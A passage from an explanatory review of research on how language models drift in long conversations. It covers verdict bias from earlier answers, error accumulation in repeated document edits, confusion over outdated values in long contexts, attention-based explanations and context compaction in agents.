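where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. D is zero when teacher and student agree exactly. No stronger model is needed as a teacher, since the student only has to match what the original model could already do with a single message.

The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems, in percent.

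| Model | CONCAT, before training | SHARDED, before | SHARDED, after | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% |

The smallest model's gain came with a 7.6-point loss on CONCAT. For the other four models, single-message accuracy changed by at most 4.4 points. After brief further training on each new task, the models also regained most of their losses on database queries and software calls.

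Results from partial versions of the training hint at the causes. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first stage alone raised SHARDED accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6%. Adding the second stage with stock replies in the history raised it to 60.0%, and using the model's own replies instead raised it to 71.7%. Teaching the model to make fewer premature guesses helped, but more of the gain came from teaching it to answer correctly after whatever it had already written.

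The test set had only about 100 problems, and the simulated user was cooperative and never changed the goal. In a small additional test, the user gave false values and corrected them later. The trained Llama-3.1-8B did about as well in this test as it did with a user who made no mistakes. Chen, Wu and Leskovec did not train any frontier models.

A second training method had similar results. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li et al., 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model both for correct answers and for holding back when a question could not yet be answered. The model rightly held back in 73.4% of cases, up from 33.5%, and its score on Laban and colleagues' benchmark rose from 62.6% to 75.1%.

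## Whether drift levels off or compounds

Whether drift, or unintended change in a pipeline's behaviour, levels off or compounds matters as much as its size. If a model becomes five points too lenient at the second item and stays there, a researcher can estimate the error and allow for it. If the model loses a little accuracy at every step, its results may be reliable at item 20 but unusable by item 500.

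A simple formula covers the main patterns. Let bₜ be how far the pipeline's behaviour at step t has moved from its starting point, for example in percentage points. Then

bₜ₊₁ = a·bₜ + c

where a is the share of the existing drift that carries over to the next step, and c is the new drift that each step adds. The table shows how b develops from zero when c is 2.

| Share carried over (a) | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Long run |
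|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Stays at 2 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 5.0 | Settles at 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | Grows steadily |
| 1.2 | 2 | 4.4 | 7.3 | 14.9 | 51.9 | Grows ever faster |

If a = 0, the drift appears at once and stays constant. If a is between 0 and 1, the drift approaches an equilibrium of c/(1 − a). With a = 0.6 and c = 2, the equilibrium is 2/0.4 = 5, where each step removes 2 (40% of 5) and adds 2. If a is 1 or more and c is positive, the drift grows without limit.

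Short experiments aren't always enough to distinguish these patterns. With a = 0.6, the drift has covered 92% of the distance to equilibrium by step 5, so a researcher who starts measuring then would see an almost constant shift.

### An immediate shift in verdicts

Temkit tested whether a model judges an item differently after a series of other verdicts. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a piece of code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy, with 21 test items of each kind. A model saw each item either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with answers. The earlier answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. Temkit ran each combination ten times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 84,088 calls.

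The bias score is the share of answers that match the history's prevailing verdict, minus the same share when there is no history. For balanced histories, Temkit used the share of "no" answers instead. The score averaged −0.054, meaning the share was about five percentage points lower with a history. In 15.3% of the combinations, the model's most common answer with a history differed from its most common answer without one. This figure was 29% for code and 6% for meals.

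Answers shifted most on uncertain items, the borderline cases where a researcher most needs a consistent judge. The average score was −0.041 for items on which a model had always given the same answer without a history, and −0.135 for items on which its answers had been fairly evenly split.

The direction of the shift is less clear than its existence. Temkit describes a pull towards the prevailing verdict, but under the paper's own formula, the score of −0.113 after mostly "no" histories means 11 points fewer "no" answers. Balanced histories gave 10 points fewer "no" answers, and mostly "yes" histories gave 5 points more "yes" answers. On this reading, every kind of history made "yes" more likely, and mostly "no" histories had the largest effect.

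Two other results in the paper are consistent with the formula. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline forum comments in all ten runs without a history, and approved them in all ten after a history of mostly "no" verdicts. On the code questions, both "yes" and "no" histories raised the probability that the model's first token was "Yes". The study therefore shows that earlier verdicts affect later ones, but it doesn't show that models imitate them.

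The average score was practically the same after 5 turns as after 50, which fits a constant shift. However, Temkit has no data for fewer than five turns, so the shift may have built up gradually before then. One exception was Llama 3.2 3B, whose probability of "Yes" on the code questions was 4 points higher after 50 turns than after 5 when the history was mostly "no", and 13 points higher when it was mostly "yes".

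Temkit also placed five "no"-heavy turns at the start, at the end or throughout an otherwise balanced 50-turn history. The scores were nearly identical (−0.36, −0.39 and −0.38), and Temkit concludes that any five biased turns are enough. But fully balanced histories of the same length had already averaged −0.375 across the two models in this test (−0.30 and −0.45), so the five "no"-heavy turns may have added nothing.

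Most of the effect came from the earlier verdicts rather than the length of the text. When Temkit replaced the verdicts with 50 factual questions, such as one about the capital of France, the shift on the code questions shrank from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B. In a different setting, *SYMBOLICDRIFT* reports that adding just one irrelevant fact about the user to the prompt changed the reasoning of four leading models by 20% to 80% more than chance variation did.

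Temkit worked alone, wrote all 63 test items, and prepared the histories instead of letting the models produce them. The software also failed to extract a verdict from 7.1% of the answers, mostly from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6. The standardised effect, which is the average score divided by its standard deviation, was −0.17. It would be −0.03 if all the missing verdicts had reduced the effect and −0.32 if they had all increased it. Both extremes are unlikely, but the missing verdicts make the size of the effect uncertain.

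A smaller experiment used the models' own answers as the history. Three models judged all 21 items of a kind in one conversation, starting with the clearly good ones. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the 14th item. The clearly bad items began at about that point, so an unbiased judge would have produced a similar rise, and the rise by itself doesn't show runaway drift. When Temkit mixed good and bad items, the bias didn't change significantly with position.

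### Movement towards an equilibrium

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, reject the common view that a model strays further from its instructions the longer a conversation lasts. They argue that drift settles at a level that depends on the model and the task. To measure it, they compare the tested model with GPT-4.1, which receives the same conversation and serves as a reference. The divergence at turn t is

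Dₜ = KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

where qₜ and pₜ are the probabilities that the tested model and the reference give to the possible next tokens, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They then fit a straight line to the change between turns:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = α + βDₜ

Adding Dₜ to both sides gives Dₜ₊₁ = (1 + β)Dₜ + α. This is the earlier formula with a = 1 + β and c = α, so the equilibrium is −α/β. A negative β means that divergence tends to fall after it has been high, which Dongre and colleagues interpret as a restoring force.

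The experiments used two kinds of conversation with open models from the Llama and Qwen families. In one, the model rewrote a passage over eight turns and had to keep to three bullet points, a formal tone and 100 to 200 words, while the user pressed for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. In the other, the model played a customer of a shop or an airline in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some runs included two reminders of the original goal.

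Divergence fluctuated in both settings but didn't keep growing. On the rewriting task, the estimated equilibrium was 14.8 for Llama-3.1-70B and 20.4 for the 8B version.

The evidence for a restoring force is much weaker. For the 70B model, α was 15.5 and β was −1.05, so a was about −0.05. Almost none of one turn's divergence carried over to the next, so the result looks like a constant shift with noise. Random numbers around a fixed average would also give a β near −1, because an unusually high number is usually followed by a lower one. Each fit also used only seven changes, from eight turns. With reminders, the 8B model had a β of −2.44, so a was −1.44. Taken literally, this means that deviations change sign and grow by 44% every turn, so the process has no stable equilibrium.

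Reminders helped in most comparisons. In the customer conversations, they reduced average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised an LLM judge's ratings of how well the model kept to its role and goal from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. On the rewriting task, the 8B model's estimated equilibrium fell to 17.6, but the 70B model's rose to 15.7.

Stable divergence from GPT-4.1 also doesn't mean stable quality, since a model can differ from GPT-4.1 in harmless ways from the first turn. One aspect of behaviour can level off while another keeps changing. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), when models were under pressure to elaborate research ideas, their adherence to constraints stopped falling after the second turn, but the ideas kept getting more complex.

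An equilibrium also doesn't have to be close to the starting point. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses persona drift, in which a model gradually departs from the character its provider specified. It cites an experiment in which Llama-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself. One proposed explanation is that a model converges on the character its training reinforced most when it has no human partner. Such a conversation could become very stable while remaining far from what the provider intended.

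### Stated views and actions

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context, and then asked the question again to see whether its expressed position had changed. They recorded a stated belief (a choice between two opposing statements) and an action that implied a position. For example, a model might say whether it supports veganism and, separately, choose a restaurant.

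In the debate and persuasion tasks, two models discussed a moral dilemma or a request that raised safety concerns, with 30 questions of each type. Persuasion lasted ten rounds. In the reading task, a model received up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, and in the research task it searched for material itself. Fifty-one political survey questions measured the effects of reading and research. The table shows the percentage of stated beliefs and actions that changed. The persuasion results are for arguments based on information.

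| Model | Debate: beliefs / actions | Persuasion: beliefs / actions | Reading: beliefs / actions | Research: beliefs / actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
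| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

The models' actions changed along with their stated beliefs, but not always to the same extent. After a debate, GPT-5 changed more of its stated beliefs than of its actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet did the reverse. Checking only a model's stated beliefs could therefore miss a change in its actions.

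When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 or Claude 4 Sonnet, most of the change in stated beliefs came in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew from two rounds to ten. When models read two conservative texts, the shift generally grew as the amount of text increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, but with two progressive texts it usually appeared early or not at all. One likely reason is that the models started out mostly progressive and had less room to move in that direction.

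Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the study's main text describes no control in which a model answers the same question twice with nothing in between. Chance is probably a minor factor for GPT-5's stated political beliefs, since only 1.7% of them changed after research, compared with 13.5% after reading. The same argument doesn't work for actions, where even the smallest figure in the table is 8.1%.

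The percentages also count changes in either direction. GPT-5's stated beliefs became 7.2 points more conservative after conservative texts and 1.4 points more progressive after progressive ones. Both net shifts are well below 13.5%, so many individual changes must have cancelled each other out.

Geng and colleagues attribute the shift after reading to the text's overall framing, because hiding the sentences most relevant to a question did not consistently reduce it. But a few relevant sentences also had a large effect by themselves. In a test on selected conservative texts and questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full text and 77% after reading only the ten most relevant sentences.

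Grok 4 received the conservative texts only in its context, so a new conversation without them would start from the model's original views. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the study's first author, incorrectly describes the model as "trained" on the texts.

Some of these changes also may not count as drift. A model that changes its answer when given a good argument may be doing what its user wants, and the debates were designed to persuade. The reading results are more relevant to a measurement pipeline, because a researcher who has a model summarise political books and then code survey answers in the same conversation would not want the books to influence the coding.

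### Errors that accumulate

Errors can compound when the output of one step becomes the input to the next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) studied this by having a model look up numbers at each turn and add them to a running total. Mistakes in the history made new ones more likely, and telling the model to check its work did not fully prevent this. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped Gemma 3 12B stay correct for longer. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models showed the same effect, but it disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

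Errors can also carry over from one edit to the next through the document itself, without any conversation history. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. In the main experiment, 19 models edited documents of a few thousand tokens each, with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but unnecessary material in the context.

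The benchmark needs no reference answers because it pairs each edit with its reverse. In one example, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would restore the original. A program for each field compares the result with the original and gives a score from 0 to 100. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each count for 40% and tips for 20%. The program ignores harmless changes, such as writing 200 g as 0.2 kg.

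Each simulation chained ten such round trips, or 20 edits, and ran every edit in a new session with complete instructions. The losses therefore don't come from a growing history or from receiving a task in pieces.

After 20 edits, the average score was 80.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5 for GPT-5.4. The study's headline figure is these three models' average loss of 25%, while the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. The scores weight the parts of a document, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. Performance varied greatly by field. Seventeen models preserved Python code almost perfectly, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields.

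If every edit had removed the same share r of the remaining content, a 25% loss after 20 edits would mean

(1 − r)²⁰ = 0.75, so r = 1 − 0.75^(1/20) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4% per edit. In terms of the earlier formula, with b as the percentage lost, a would be 0.986 and c would be 1.4. The equilibrium would be 1.4/0.014 = 100, so the loss would level off only when nothing was left.

In practice, most round trips caused little or no damage, while a few caused drops of 10 to 30 points or more. Drops of at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. A steady loss of 1.4% per edit would never produce a drop that large, because each round trip would lower the score by less than 3 points. At least one large drop occurred within 20 edits in 55% of simulations with GPT-5.4 and 38% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

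An average of 75 therefore describes few documents well. Some come through nearly intact and others are seriously damaged, so checking a few edits may reveal nothing wrong. Even a careful reader may miss the damage, because while weaker models mostly deleted content, the strongest ones more often kept it but introduced errors.

The losses also slowed, though Laban and colleagues found no sign of a plateau. The three strongest models lost an average of 18 points over the first ten edits and 7 over the next ten. In a longer run, GPT-5.4 scored 72.9 after 20 edits and 58.7 after 100. If it had kept losing the same share of its score every 20 edits, it would have ended at about 21.

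Drift may have slowed partly because some documents or edits are much harder than others and fail early. GPT-5.4 had a large drop in 13.9% of simulations during the first round trip. If every later round trip had carried the same risk, 78% of simulations would have had at least one large drop by the end, instead of 55%. The longer simulations also repeated the same edits, and content lost the first time couldn't be lost again.

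Short tests predicted long-run performance poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20. Irrelevant documents lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two edits, but by 6.3 after 20. Each additional 1,000 tokens of document length lowered its score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 after 20. Laban and colleagues describe this as a snowball effect, but the effect of length grew more slowly than the number of edits. At the initial rate, it would have reached 7 points after 20 edits.

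Giving four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code lowered their final scores by an average of 6 points. The agent system was basic, and a better one might protect the documents better. Models are also improving quickly at this task. GPT-4o scored 14.7 after 20 edits, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. The 25% figure is for the best models of early 2026, and newer models may lose less.

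### Why documents accumulate errors and verdicts may not

When a pipeline assigns occupation codes in one conversation, a wrong code for item 10 does not change the text of item 11. The mistake can affect the code for item 11 only by influencing how the model reads that text, so the model can still code the item correctly.

That influence appears too weak to sustain itself. The share of "no" answers differed by 80 points between Temkit's mostly "no" and mostly "yes" histories. Even if both histories pulled the model towards the prevailing verdict, as Temkit's text claims, their combined effect was 11.3 + 5.3 = 16.6 points. Each extra point of "no" in the history would then add about 0.2 points to the chance of another "no". With a = 0.2, a bias that starts at 4 points would grow only to 4/(1 − 0.2) = 5 points. The 0.2 figure is a rough average, and the influence is stronger for uncertain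 items.

An edited document has no such limit. If a model changes 200 g of butter to 800 g, the next edit starts from 800 g, and nothing in the file shows that the number changed. The whole error carries over, so a is 1 for existing damage, and each new mistake adds to it. A wrong entry can also spread, for instance when a later edit includes it in a total.

A fresh context for each item removes the influence of earlier verdicts, but it can't repair a damaged file. What each step reads is therefore important in survey coding. If the pipeline codes every response from the original text, a mistake usually affects only that response. But an agent that repeatedly rewrites a master file of responses and codes can change records it had already coded correctly, and every later analysis will use the altered version.

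## Long contexts and outdated values

A pipeline that codes survey responses in one conversation accumulates text, and some of that text goes out of date. Suppose the research team first tells the model to code delivery riders as "Other", later assigns them to category 5, and finally moves them to category 8. The first two rules are now outdated values, meaning they have been replaced but remain in the context. If the model codes a rider as "Other" at item 400, the cause could be the length of the conversation or the competing rules. To find out which, a researcher needs a second conversation of the same length that states only the final rule.

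### The effect of length alone

The best-known evidence on length is Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which tested 18 models and found that long prompts work badly. Chroma benefits from this finding because it sells retrieval software, which shortens prompts by selecting relevant passages. However, it published its code so that others can check the result.

In one experiment, models answered 306 questions about earlier chats using either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. In another, models had to find a sentence hidden in a long text. As the text got longer, accuracy fell faster when the sentence was less similar to the question. Adding similar but wrong sentences also lowered accuracy. One of those wrong sentences was an outdated value, a writing tip the speaker no longer believed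 in.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of length, because the long version of the chat test also makes the model search for the answer among misleading passages. Part of the gap for Claude models came from declining to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the history gave no dates, although it did. In a survey pipeline, such a reply is easier to catch than a wrong code.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether long inputs hurt performance even when a model can retrieve the relevant text. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and put filler between the two. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the evidence and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 academic knowledge questions, but its accuracy on those questions fell by 24.2%.

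The researchers then replaced the filler with blank spaces, and finally blocked the model from attending to the filler. The model then used the same tokens as in the short prompt, and only the distance between evidence and question differed. Blocking attention requires access to a model's internals, so the commercial models received spaces instead. The table shows accuracy in percent without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it.

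| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, filler blocked | Mistral-7B, filler blocked | GPT-4o, spaces | Gemini 2.0, spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97 → 47 | 66 → 32 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| School mathematics | 86 → 67 | 65 → 49 | 88 → 81 | 83 → 89 |
| Academic knowledge | 63 → 42 | 54 → 42 | 82 → 81 | 82 → 78 |
| Writing code | 57 → 7 | 35 → 27 | 68 → 65 | 86 → 84 |

Length alone clearly hurt the two small models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost little, and Gemini improved at mathematics. The study also tested a Claude model, but its figures look faulty because the results for adding variables and for writing code are identical.

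Du and colleagues propose having the model copy out the relevant evidence, then asking the question in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral-7B's mathematics score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a question-answering test. The method fails if the model copies out the wrong passage.

### Current models on long inputs

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. It compared each model's average score across lengths up to 128,000 tokens with its average across lengths up to 1 million. Overall scores fell by a mean of 24.3%, with losses ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. Some of the loss occurred because the software cut the middle out of any input that exceeded a model's context window.

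The losses depended heavily on the task. GPT-5.2 still scored 98 out of 100 at learning from examples in the prompt, but its average on the retrieval test fell from 88 to 47, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 85 to 50. Lengths above 128,000 tokens make up about 88% of the full range, so these averages imply scores of roughly 42 and 45 on the longer inputs.

That retrieval test also combines the effects of length and competition between similar requests. The model must reproduce the answer to a particular one of eight similar requests in a long conversation, so it can fail by choosing the wrong request.

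In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) instead held input length roughly constant. In one task, models searched about 128,000 tokens of random letter strings for five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several of the simplest versions. Accuracy generally fell when they added near-misses, such as a run with one pair swapped, or used shorter strings so that the same number of tokens contained more candidates. A cap of 16,000 output tokens may have contributed by cutting some searches short, but the input was no longer than in the simpler versions.

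For comparison, 500 survey responses of 100 tokens each total 50,000 tokens. At that length, what the context contains probably affects a leading model's performance more than how long the context is.

### Recalling the latest value

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, like a patient's log that records blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125. Each category received between 3 and 400 values, and the model had to report the last one. Each time the number of updates doubled, accuracy fell by roughly the same number of percentage points. Wrong answers were mostly earlier values from the same category.

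To rule out length, Wang and Sun kept the stream fixed and varied how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked about two categories, but its accuracy was below 5% with 46. Length can't explain that drop, but the control varies the number of answers required rather than the number of outdated values.

Instructions to forget earlier values barely helped, and errors clustered just before the instruction. It worked better to insert a fake exchange in which a user asked for all the current values, an assistant answered, and the user then began a new list. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash handled 150 updates per category as well as it had handled 30 to 45 without it.

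In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models similar streams and asked for either the first value or the latest one. As the number of values per category rose from 3 to 300, average accuracy fell from 94% to 25% for the first value and from 94% to 3% for the latest. All 39 models did better overall on the first value. Both questions followed identical text, so length can't explain the difference in accuracy.

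The gap between first-value and latest-value scores varied widely. On a summary scale with a maximum of about 188, o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest values, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. Some of these summary scores contain errors. GPT-5 has the same first-value score as o1, although its accuracy with 300 values was 38% and o1's was 100%. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early tokens receive extra attention because every later token can attend to them, but they did not examine any model's internals to check this.

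### Overwrites with length held constant

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) added the missing control for prompt length. They reassigned a variable several times and asked for its current value, using unrelated lines to make prompts with and without overwrites equally long.

When no variable was overwritten, Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect at every prompt length. With two outdated values, its accuracy was 91% in prompts of 20 lines and 70% in prompts of 80 lines. With eight, it was 51% at 20 lines and 38% at 80. Longer prompts therefore reduced accuracy mainly when they contained outdated values. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable.

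Larger models handled more revisions. In 320-line prompts with 64 outdated values, GPT-4o gave an outdated value in 7 of 50 cases and Qwen2.5-72B in 11. Both models were correct on every prompt of the same length without overwrites. In all seven of its errors, GPT-4o gave one of the two most recent outdated values, which doesn't fit a general preference for the earliest text.

Guo and colleagues also tested 36 scenarios with 256 outdated values. GPT-4o was right in only 4, even when it could reason briefly, but it answered all 36 controls correctly. Reasoning models had largely solved plain overwrites. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was right in 34 scenarios.

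Four reasoning models also did well when they had to book venues or schedule meetings after a series of changes to the requirements. With the full history in context, each chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The other responses were cut short, were missing or broke the required format, and no readable decision was wrong. This task is closer than the 256-value test to using a coding scheme that a team has revised a few times.

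### Logs of 2,048 operations

Newer models failed on a harder task. Guo and colleagues wrote 40 logs in which parcels or software builds move between 16 slots. A typical line rotates the contents of two to four slots. The model must ignore lines marked as cancelled or as tests, and after 2,048 operations it must name the item in one slot. For comparison, each log also had a snapshot prompt that listed the final contents of every slot.

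| Model | Correct from the full log | Correct from the snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Nine of Opus 4.8's failed responses reached the limit of 128,000 output tokens without an answer. The other 13 named an item that had been in the slot earlier.

These results don't show that the models confuse old and new values as Qwen2.5-7B does. The snapshot is much shorter than the log and leaves nothing to work out, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length or of outdated values. The 13 answers that named old items are also weak evidence, because a slot's contents change more than 200 times in such a log. With only 16 items, almost any wrong answer would name an item the slot once held.

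One of Opus 4.8's published errors looks like a slip in a long calculation. The model traced the item backwards correctly through 210 moves, then failed to follow it to the next slot. At that rate, a full trace takes about 280 moves. If each move had the same independent risk of error, a risk of one in 500 would be enough to produce the 58% accuracy of Opus 4.8's completed answers.

A small follow-up suggests that competing operations caused the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on all four pilot logs. It solved all four when the researchers marked every operation as cancelled, which left the number of tokens unchanged, so length was not the obstacle. It also solved all four when they cancelled only the operations that didn't affect the answer. This left the same number of necessary moves, but the model no longer had to pick them out from hundreds of others. A repeat with 40 logs stopped after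 18 answers, all correct, because the researchers ran out of credit.

### Why a model may choose an old value

To find out why models make errors on plain overwrites, Guo and colleagues examined small open models, mainly using 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences for music, meals or ways of learning. Their explanation has four steps.

1. Each layer computes attention in many separate units, called heads. A head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector for each earlier token, and the comparison gives a score. The softmax function, the same formula that converts token scores into probabilities, turns these scores into attention weights.
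2. The current value remains in the model's internal vectors. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the value from the last layer. When Qwen2.5-7B wrongly gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current value an average probability of 85%. For Llama-3.1-8B the figure was 82%. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave it 3% to 6%.
3. Overwrites shift attention towards the old values. In Qwen2.5-7B, the old values' share of the attention was 19.4 points higher when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.
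4. The keys of the old values influence the answer. For 120 prompts that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong, the researchers built near-identical prompts that it got right, then copied parts of the successful run into the failed one. Copying the keys of the old values closed 49% of the gap in answer scores between the two runs. Copying the key of the current value made the gap wider.

The softmax function shows how old values can win collectively. If the current value has score s and the k old values have scores s₁ to sₖ, the current value's share of the attention among them is

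a = eˢ / (eˢ + e^s₁ + … + e^sₖ)

Suppose the current value scores 2 and seven old values score 1 each. Since e² is about 7.39 and seven times e¹ is about 19.03, the current value gets 7.39/26.42, or 28%, of the attention. With the same scores, it would get 73% if there were one old value and 4% if there were 64. To get half the attention against seven old values, its score would have to exceed theirs by ln 7, or about 1.95, instead of 1.

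In the example, however, each old value gets only about 10% of the attention, so the current value is still the strongest single candidate. Guo and colleagues' theory assumes that the model copies a value with a probability equal to its attention weight, which would make it wrong 72% of the time. But in most of their experiments the model chose the likeliest token, and a model that did so in this example would answer correctly. An error then requires at least one old value to outscore the current one. This happened in one head of Pythia-160M, a very small model, where the strongest old value scored 0.26 higher than the current one on average when the answer was wrong. The theory allows for this because a score also depends on a token's position, and the more recent position does not always score higher.

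The evidence for each claim comes from different models:

| Claim | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The current value stays readable after a wrong answer | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Pythia-160M | Yes, but much less clearly in Pythia |
| Overwrites shift attention towards old values | Two Pythia, two Qwen and one Llama model | Yes in all five, even when the answer is right |
| Old values get more attention in wrong answers than in right ones | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Clear in Qwen; 1.2 points in Llama, which could be chance |
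| Replacing or removing components changes the answer | Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-160M | Yes in both |

None of these tests involved GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8, whose internals are not public. The probe detects the information but does not show that the model uses it.

The wording of the dialogues raises a further doubt, because in half of them the user later says "I am still thinking about" the old choice, which a reader could take as a change of mind. When Guo and colleagues rewrote the remark to say the choice was no longer current, Qwen2.5-7B's old-value answers in those dialogues fell from 85% to 26%, and GPT-4o's fell from 19% to zero. The tests on the models' internals used the original wording, so some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings of the remark.

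Even when the old choice was explicitly marked as outdated, the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, returned it in 37% of dialogues when the remark came shortly before the question and in 15% when the remark came much earlier.

### Redirecting attention

If misdirected attention causes the errors, correcting it should fix them. Guo and colleagues used a program to find the current and old values in each dialogue. They then added β to the scores of the current value in selected heads and subtracted β from those of the old values. In the example above, β = 0.5 changes the scores to 2.5 and 0.5, which raises the current value's share from 28% to 51%. They adjusted β to each input for five models and fixed it in advance for the other two. They also tested a plain reminder, which stated the current value just before the question. The table shows accuracy in percent on 960 dialogues.

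| Model | Unchanged | Attention redirected | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 95 | 99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 93 | 69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 89 | 65 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 81 | 98 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47 | 92 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (fixed β) | 38 | 69 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (fixed β) | 41 | 42 | 99 |

In the five models with an adjustable β, at least 98% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. Applying the same procedure to randomly chosen heads or positions brought no comparable gain, and reversing it lowered accuracy. These results support the claim that attention can control which value these models return, but they don't prove that attention caused the original errors.

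The method is of little practical use yet. It needs access to the model's internals, and it locates the current value with a program that relies on the dialogues' fixed phrasing and could have answered the question itself. A reminder works through any API, but it also requires the current value to be tracked outside the model. A pipeline that stores its current coding rules in a separate file already does this, and can put only the latest rules in each prompt.

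## What is lost when a context is summarised

Most agents compact a long history, usually by replacing it with a model-written summary. A summary can remove outdated values, but it can also omit a rule that still applies, and the model then has no sign that anything is missing.

### How compaction works

Compaction usually follows four steps.

1. The agent software checks the length of the history against a threshold. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the trigger as ℓ(Hₜ) ≥ αL, where ℓ(Hₜ) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the context window and α is a fraction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual α at 90–95%. *Slipstream* (2026) describes agents that compact much earlier, because long contexts can hurt performance.
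2. The software sends the model the history with a request for a summary. One of Anthropic's prompts asks for anything that would help to continue the task, such as its current state and the next steps. The prompt in Pi, an open-source coding agent, has fixed headings, including one for constraints and preferences.
3. The summary replaces the history. The system prompt stays in the context, but the user's earlier messages often don't.
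4. The agent carries on from the summary. When the context fills up again, the model summarises a history that begins with the previous summary.

Many agents keep the full transcript on disk, so the software could write each summary from the original text. Tirmazi and colleagues explain that it normally doesn't, because this would be slow and expensive. With Claude Fable 5, reading a history of 800,000 tokens and writing a summary of 100,000 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes, and the agent would have to do this for every user query.

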